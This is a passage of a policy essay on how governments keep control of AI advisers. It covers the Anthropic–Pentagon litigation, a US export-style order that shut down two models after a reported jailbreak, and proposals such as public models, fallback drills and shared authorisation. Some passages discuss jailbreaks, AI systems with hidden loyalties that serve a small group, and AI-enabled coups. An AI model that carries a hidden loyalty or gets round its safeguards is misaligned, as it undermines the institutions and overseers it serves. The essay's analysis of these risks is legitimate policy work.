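The D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break", since checking each system that used Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. Anthropic argued that ending its contracts in the ordinary way would have done less damage to its reputation. The judges thought an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban.

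The Pentagon had not followed the Act's procedure for warning a supplier, but the majority called this harmless because Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway. This reasoning is troubling because the procedure is meant to make officials reconsider, yet the duty to listen would count for less when an official was more firmly decided. Lin had refused to make the same assumption about the defence statute, since better information might have changed Hegseth's mind. For example, Michael's memo was wrong about whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, and the company could have corrected it quickly.

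The two courts also disagreed about free speech, although they had largely the same evidence. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract. The Pentagon had put up with years of Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and kept negotiating even after the company published articles calling for limits. Lin thought the same negotiations showed that officials did not really fear the company and had wanted to make a public example of it before quietly reaching a deal.

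The timing does not show whether speech played a part in the ban, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal but also on the day of the contract deadline. The memo is better evidence, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding that speech played no part. The Pentagon might still have excluded Claude from its own systems if Amodei had refused privately, since it considered the clause essential. But the dispute over a contract term does much less to explain Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for that order, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing it.

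### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the Act, after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a common rule for interpreting statutes, a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, and Anthropic had built its restrictions openly.

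She also warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review gives two examples of how broadly that reading could apply. A company that can suspend an online service when a customer does not pay could "deny" the government access, and a developer who can send out updates could "manipulate" the program. No court has approved such a case, but the examples follow fairly directly from a reading in which motives do not matter. The majority's test also hardly separates Anthropic from its competitors, whose models are products of training too.

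The majority's reading of "any person" is the plainer one, as the phrase is clearly wider than "adversary" in the defence statute. But Henderson better explains why Congress put the word "maliciously" in the list. If a supplier could fall under the Act for innocent changes to a product, the government would rarely need to prove that a change was malicious.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

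On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to reconcile with the number of contractors who had to search their software for Claude. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive.

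Until then, both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies do not have to follow Trump's order, and companies can use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### The letter of 12 June

The second dispute began while the Pentagon cases were in court. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter ordered the company to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

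The order did not mention American users, but within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality and had no other quick way to be sure of obeying. A company can estimate a customer's location from their computer's address, but the order covered a French citizen in Boston and not an American in Paris. Blocking foreign addresses would therefore have left many prohibited users connected. Business customers are even harder to sort. If a bank in Chicago connects its software to the model, 4,000 employees may send requests through one account, and Anthropic has no record of their nationalities.

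A partial exemption followed on 26 June, and general access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The shutdown applied only to these two Anthropic models, and foreign officials using either one lost access along with everyone else. The effect on government work is uncertain, but it was probably smaller than it would have been for an older model, since few offices can have built much on models so new.

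### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered people in America. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

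How far this power reaches depends on what exactly is being exported. There are three candidates:

- The model's parameters, or weights. Sending these abroad resembles an ordinary export most closely, because whoever receives them can run the model. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers it might need to fix the problem.
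- Dangerous answers. The regulations cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such software may therefore count. A summary of a fisheries report would not.
- Any use of the model at all. Only this would justify the order as Anthropic described it, and it is the most doubtful. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not reach that far.

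The government could still argue that it had to block all foreign use because Anthropic's filters would not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how well the filters worked.

### A security measure or a weapon

The two sides disagreed about that. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after the company refused.

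Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software weaknesses. The company said the government already knew of them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is right, switching off two models did little to keep the information from an attacker.

The order's form supports the view that it was a security measure, not an attempt to pressure allies. It named no country and contained no demands on foreign governments. It also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in America, which would have been unnecessary in a measure aimed at France or Germany. The administration also wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. A government using AI as leverage would more likely have cut off one country and set conditions for restoring access.

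The evidence of hostility towards Anthropic itself is stronger. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth said the order proved he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Officials who disliked the company could still have had a genuine reason to act on the jailbreak, and Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger because it had two new products to sell. An independent tester would have had to try the jailbreak on Fable 5 and its competitors to find out which account was closer to the truth.

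The motive made little practical difference to a foreign ministry, however. The ministry had no part in the dispute over the jailbreak and no way to appeal, and it would have lost the model for the same number of days regardless. An office that needed an answer from Fable 5 on 13 June could not get one, whatever the US government's view of France.

Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that governments should be able to block a model if outside testers find its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such orders. Such rules would protect Anthropic better than its foreign customers, because an American law could give the company a hearing without giving the customers a say.

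### Where the model ran

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because customers used them on servers it controlled. It could not have switched off the Claude models already installed on the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth had said that American soldiers would never be "held hostage" by a technology company, but his department was much better protected from a sudden shutdown than a foreign ministry with an ordinary subscription. In the terms of section 1, the Pentagon could run, test and end its version of Claude by itself. Anthropic could still decide how to train the next version and on what terms to supply it.

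Anthropic's limits also could do little to restrain the Pentagon once it was willing to change suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. Hegseth said many other companies had never raised Anthropic's concerns. When only one supplier insists on a limit, the government will usually switch to another, and its use of AI may not change.

A smaller country would have less choice. If only one company offers a good model in the country's language, that company's usage policy could determine what the country's ministries do with AI, and an order from the company's own government could stop them from using the model at all. Ukraine accepted a similar dependence when it moved its records to foreign clouds, but an encrypted copy of a land register is still useful if it is moved to another supplier. A ministry that loses access to a hosted model keeps only its own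 documents and the answers it has saved.

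## Proposals for keeping control of an AI adviser

A government can try to keep control of an AI adviser in four main ways. It can own the model. It can buy models but own the software and records around them. It can divide command of the system among several offices, so that no leader controls it alone. Or it can pass laws that require officials to give reasons and that forbid some uses. Governments have barely tried most of these, so the case for each depends more on argument than on results.

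### A model in public hands

Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, want career civil servants to design and build the AI tools that the US government needs, most urgently in national security. Their main concern is who makes policy. When an American agency writes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. When it buys an AI system, the agency and the supplier make much of the policy as they set the system up, and the public does not see those choices. For example, if an immigration agency published a draft rule telling officers to treat a six-month gap in someone's work record as suspicious, employers and lawyers would object. If the agency instead added a line to an AI assistant's instructions, the change could take effect the same afternoon without the public seeing it.

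Building the assistant in-house would not make that line public, because a civil servant could write it as easily as a contractor. Goodwin and Salem rely on career officials to notice lines like this and warn Congress. They cite the civil servant whose disclosure during President Trump's first term drew attention to the withholding of military aid to Ukraine and led to impeachment proceedings. This safeguard works only if officials can speak up without losing their jobs.

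Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, gave similar advice in October 2026. It warned that the country could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. According to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*, the council recommended exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, while keeping access to the most advanced foreign systems. It also wanted one person in government to lead on AI. Ministers had split up the department responsible for AI three months earlier.

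A model can be British without being publicly governed. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* describes Lumen Sovereign, which the private firm Cosine plans to train entirely on British infrastructure with support from companies such as HSBC and BAE Systems. A ministry that used it would be less exposed to US government orders, but Cosine could still raise the price, withdraw the model or be sold.

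Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in two sizes on 2 September 2025, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The federal government funded and supported the work, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025). Unlike most makers of open-weight models, the developers published the training data and code as well as the parameters. AI Singapore, which builds models for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus partly because it could find out exactly what data the model was trained on. A second release in July 2026 added step-by-step reasoning and the ability to handle more than text, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

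The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino has to translate many confidential documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the canton's computer centre has installed a translation tool that runs Apertus on a closed system. Ticino therefore has all five powers of custody over its translator. The licence lets the canton keep using its copy whatever the developers do next. ti&m, a Swiss technology company, also mentions trials at the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich.

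Translation is a favourable test because a bilingual official can find mistakes by comparing the two texts, whereas nobody can check advice on pension reform that way. Open training data would not help much either. An auditor could learn which documents about pensions the model was trained on, but not why it recommended raising the retirement age.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares rough figures for the cost of different kinds of national control. The cost depends on how good the model has to be.

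| What the state pays for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Training one of the world's leading models | More than $1 billion for a single run by 2027 |
| Running existing models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

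A state that spends less than the leading companies can still match their older models, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If cost is proportional to computing, this gives a simple estimate of the delay:

delay in months = 8 × log₂(leader's spending / state's spending)

A state that spends a tenth as much as the leader would be about 27 months behind, and one that spends a hundredth as much would be about 53 months behind. Cheaper hardware would shorten these delays. But the formula holds only if the state learns of every improvement in method at once, and companies keep many of them secret. The leaders also raise their spending every year, so the state would have to raise its own just as fast to stay 27 months behind.

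Officials might ignore a public model that is two years out of date. Britain's central Redbox lost out to Microsoft's tools even though it used leading commercial models. This is a serious objection to using a public model as a general assistant, but it matters much less for translating letters or sorting consultation responses, where a two-year-old model may be good enough and confidentiality may matter more.

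### Buying the model and owning the rest

A government can also accept that companies make the best models and try to keep control of everything else. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) call this aim "decision sovereignty", which a state has if it controls which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when versions change, what limits apply, what goes into the records, and who gives final approval. The paper responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the design would also suit a civilian ministry.

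In this design, all communication between the model and the decision-maker goes through state-owned software. The software sends the model a question, receives an answer in a fixed format, applies the government's own checks and passes the result to a person. The fixed format makes the model replaceable. If every model must return a district, a restriction level and the readings it relied on, the drought tool in section 1 can switch models without anyone rewriting the rest of the tool.

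Version pinning prevents unannounced changes in the advice, but only while the supplier offers the pinned version. The ministry can pin a model indefinitely only if it has a copy of the model's parameters and machines that can run it.

Fallback operation means deciding in advance what to use when the main model is unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model. They want governments to keep their own copy of that model, because the website that distributes it could close as easily as a supplier's service. In case all of these fail, the ministry needs a method that requires no AI, such as a written rule and somebody who knows how to apply it.

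A ministry must also know which models it already uses. Goodwin and Salem point out that Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. An agency that bought from all three might mistake one model for three different advisers.

The state should keep the logs, because otherwise the history of its decisions belongs to a company it may need to leave. Storing them inside the country is not enough. The House of Lords Library quotes the British cloud company Civo, which warns that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever the data is held, and that the provider has no legal duty to tell the customer. Civo competes with those providers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the point. TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, an opinion piece by the head of an AI company, argues that a hospital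 could keep every record in Britain and still rely on software that only the original provider can operate.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and report no tests. They also keep their system's internal methods secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it works. But the general approach has official support. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US president told national-security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

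The surrounding software cannot change what is inside the model. Wei and Shu want the state to control "refusal logic", but a company trains many refusals into the model before delivery. If the model refuses openly, the software can send the question elsewhere. If it gives a vague or slanted answer in the correct format, the software will probably pass it on. Replacing the model may not help either, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

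A fallback model is also usually worse than the model it replaces. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models. British and American government testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. The closed models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the gap between open and closed models has fluctuated. The gap also differs by task, so a ministry has to measure it on its own questions.

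Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running the model is much harder, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors. Governments may also distrust the best fallback because it is Chinese. Estonia's justice ministry put two other Chinese models on its red list, and the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models the month Kimi K3 appeared.

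### The supplier disappears at nine o'clock

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching from hosted models to open models run on their own machines. The ministry of agriculture in section 1 could run such a drill. Suppose it still buys its drought recommendations from a company, but now uses the service through its own software and has an open-weight model in its own data centre. Water officers in twelve districts must sign their orders by 1 p.m. on Monday.

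| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The ministry's engineers block the connection to the supplier without telling the water officers. |
| 9:05 | Three requests in a row fail. The software sends the readings to the stored model, and a notice on every screen names the model in use. |
| 9:20 | Engineers run 40 past cases through the stored model. It agrees with the supplier's model in 35. In the other five, all from districts with silted reservoirs, it recommends a lower level. |
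| 9:40 | The duty manager accepts the stored model for nine districts and withholds its advice for the three with silted reservoirs. |
| 10:00 | She telephones the ministry's last hydrologist, who now works in another department. |
| 10:30 | An officer searches for last year's orders, but the search fails because it uses an embedding model from the same supplier. |
| 12:15 | The hydrologist finishes the three remaining districts, using the old written rules. |
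| 12:50 | The last officer signs. |

The ministry meets its deadline only because one person answers the telephone. It also learns that its document search depends on the supplier. To fix this, engineers must store a second embedding model and process every document with it before the next emergency.

The 9:20 test measures agreement, not accuracy, so the supplier's model may have been wrong in those five cases. The hydrologist should review them after the drill.

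The engineers should run the same 40 cases again before they switch back to the supplier, because the model may have changed. When Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 in July 2026, the model had tighter safeguards than before. A ministry that reconnected automatically could have found that some of its usual requests no longer worked.

One ministry's drill can also make a shared fallback look better than it is. Suppose the government has one emergency data centre that can serve 400 officials at once. The agriculture ministry needs it for 150 officials, so its drill goes well. In a real shutdown, ten ministries of that size would need it for 1,500 officials at once. At least one drill should therefore include all ten, and ministers should decide beforehand whose requests can wait.

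### Dividing command within the state

Owning the system or preparing for a shutdown protects a government from outsiders, but neither restrains the person in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers, lawyers and administrators, and any of them can refuse, delay or tell a newspaper. If AI systems that obey only the president can do most of that work, it matters much less whether the remaining people refuse.

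An AI system might have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly favouring whoever arranged its training. Ordinary tests might not reveal this. A few people might also get exclusive use of AI abilities in planning, persuasion or cyberattack that nobody else in the state could match.

The first part of the argument is well supported. The dismissal of the American labour statistics chief in 2025 did not change the figures, largely because falsifying them would have required many people's help. The claim that AI could replace those people is a forecast, and today's assistants cannot arrest anyone or occupy a television station. But an AI adviser could have a smaller effect much sooner. A leader who now needs a dozen analysts and lawyers to work out an illegal plan has a dozen potential witnesses, but if an assistant does the analysis, there may be none until the order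 goes out.

One remedy is shared authorisation, which would require a second signature for changes to the system itself, such as replacing the model, rewriting its hidden instructions or restricting who can read the logs. Requiring one for every question a minister asks would be impractical. The second signature should come from someone the minister cannot dismiss. The national auditor is a poor choice, because she would later have to audit changes she had approved.

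Auditors and legislatures need access to the government's AI adviser. An auditor could read its instructions and logs, and put her own questions to the version that ministers use. A parliamentary committee could have the same model, so that the government would not be the only side able to produce analysis quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend sharing advanced systems among several parties and buying systems for critical uses from more than one provider.

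The main drawbacks are delay and lost candour. A finance minister may want to ask what would happen if a large bank failed, but she will not do so if the opposition can read the question the next day. A law could give the auditor immediate access to the logs, under a duty of secrecy, and open them to the legislature after some years. But the legislature would have no logs to read if the assistant deleted its records after 30 days, as the central Redbox did.

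Such checks also take power from people whom voters chose. An unelected board that can block a new government's changes can protect the previous government's policies, and voters will not know whom to blame when something fails. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended a ninety-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the decision as part of an effort to clarify who is responsible for what the government does. He accepts that unclear responsibility is a real problem but thinks the Court's solution makes government less capable.

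The objection is convincing against a board that can veto policies, but much weaker against one that controls only changes to the system and its records. Under the second kind of board, a minister can still reject the assistant's advice, ask a human adviser and sign any order the law allows. Voters will also find it easier to hold her responsible if she cannot erase the record of what she asked. In the United States, though, the president might now be able to dismiss a board inside the executive branch, so access for Congress and its auditors may be a more durable protection.

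### Reasons, contracts and legal limits

Courts can act as a check only if they have something to examine. A language model's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence, so it is more useful to check whether the official's stated reason agrees with the record. Suppose a water officer justifies an order by writing that reservoirs are at 38 per cent and that rainfall over ninety days was less than half the usual amount. A farmer can check both figures, whichever model suggested the order, but he could not check a statement that "the system identified an elevated risk".

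Caputo proposes three additions to American administrative law. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions as part of the official record of a decision. A large enough change to a model would count as a change to the rule it applies and require the same public procedure. Courts would defer to an agency when it had properly audited its AI, instead of deferring to its general expertise.

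The second proposal would have caught the unannounced change in the drought service, which issues one recommendation a week for each of twelve districts, or 624 a year. Before installing a new model, the ministry could run last year's readings through it and count how many recommendations change. Farmers will hardly notice five changes in both directions, but if 90 recommendations change and nearly all become stricter, the ministry is in effect adopting a new drought policy, and farmers should have a chance to comment. Someone has to choose the threshold for consulting farmers beforehand, or officials will decide after seeing the result.

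Such procedures can become very slow. Caputo gives the example of a recent American air-quality standard, where changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction. An agency that had to go through this whenever it replaced a model would keep using an old one. Caputo hopes that AI will make oversight easier by helping judges and legislators search long records. That may well work, but if the court's AI assistant is prone to overlook the same kind of error as the agency's, both will miss it.

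Courts that defer to audits run a different risk, because an audit usually measures overall performance. A system that decides 98 per cent of 10,000 benefit claims correctly may easily pass, but 200 people will still get the wrong decision. Those people need a court to look at their own records, however good the audit was.

The law can also forbid some uses. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress bar contractors from supplying the Pentagon with AI capable of autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, or else require the department to certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. Their precedent is Section 889 of a 2019 defence act, which restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. A statutory limit applies to every supplier, and it addresses the complaint that unelected executives are making policy.

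A ban on capabilities would be hard to write, however. A model that can summarise 10,000 letters to a ministry can also summarise 10,000 people's location records, so a strict ban would exclude nearly every language model. A ban on uses avoids this problem but requires that someone outside the department be able to read the logs.

American purchasing rules already address dependence on one supplier. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to guard against it and recommends contract terms on passing knowledge to the agency, moving data and models elsewhere, and making licences and prices clear. The memorandum does not apply to national-security systems. Wei and Shu add that such guidance stresses rollback rights and testing before a new version goes into use, but they argue that good contract terms are not enough if a system is built around a single model.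 The rules are also easy to change. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued about six months earlier.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring automatic logs, technical documentation and human oversight for systems it calls high-risk, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum or policing. But the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will mostly cover decisions about individuals, so an assistant that helps a cabinet choose between two budgets will usually fall outside them. The Act also exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

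A legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. The Australian government kept using income averaging in its Robodebt scheme despite many defeats in tribunals. A stronger rule would have let a tribunal stop the practice for everyone after finding it unlawful in one case.

### Where the approaches conflict

A state-owned model would free a government from its supplier's limits, but it would also give the leader more power. Goodwin and Salem find it troubling that a company's resolve, rather than a law, stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons. Yet their plan for in-house tools would remove the company's ability to refuse. If a state model refused certain requests, the leader could order its engineers to retrain it.

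Losing an outside supplier that can refuse might matter little, since the Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours. But Anthropic could explain its refusal in public, whereas an engineer with a security clearance might go to prison for doing the same. Her job may also have become less secure. Caputo notes that the American government has been reclassifying some career officials so that it can dismiss them at will. A country that wants an in-house model for sensitive work should therefore enact the legal limits and protect its staff before adopting one.

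Apertus, a model that universities develop and publish, suggests a partial solution. If a ministry uses an unaltered copy, an auditor can confirm this in minutes by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the published version. Any retraining changes the fingerprint, even if it only teaches the model the ministry's vocabulary. The auditor would then know that someone had altered the model, but would still have to find out how.

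Shared authorisation also conflicts with a quick fallback. In the drill, the software changed models within five minutes, and a board could not have met in that time. The board could approve the stored model in advance, but a minister who preferred that model's advice might then declare an emergency to get it. The approval should therefore expire after a few days unless the board renews it.

Logs help auditors, but a minister could use the same records to see which officials had asked the AI adviser whether her plan was legal. Officials who expected this would stop asking. The ministry could replace names with codes in its own copy and leave the key with the auditor, although in a small team the questions alone might reveal who wrote them.

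A single public model for the whole government would make the government less dependent on foreign companies, but every ministry would be prone to the same errors. It would also go against the advice of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar to use several providers, since one hidden loyalty or altered set of instructions could affect every ministry. A country that can afford only one public model might do better to keep it for confidential work, emergencies and the auditor's second opinion, and let ministries use different commercial models for the rest.
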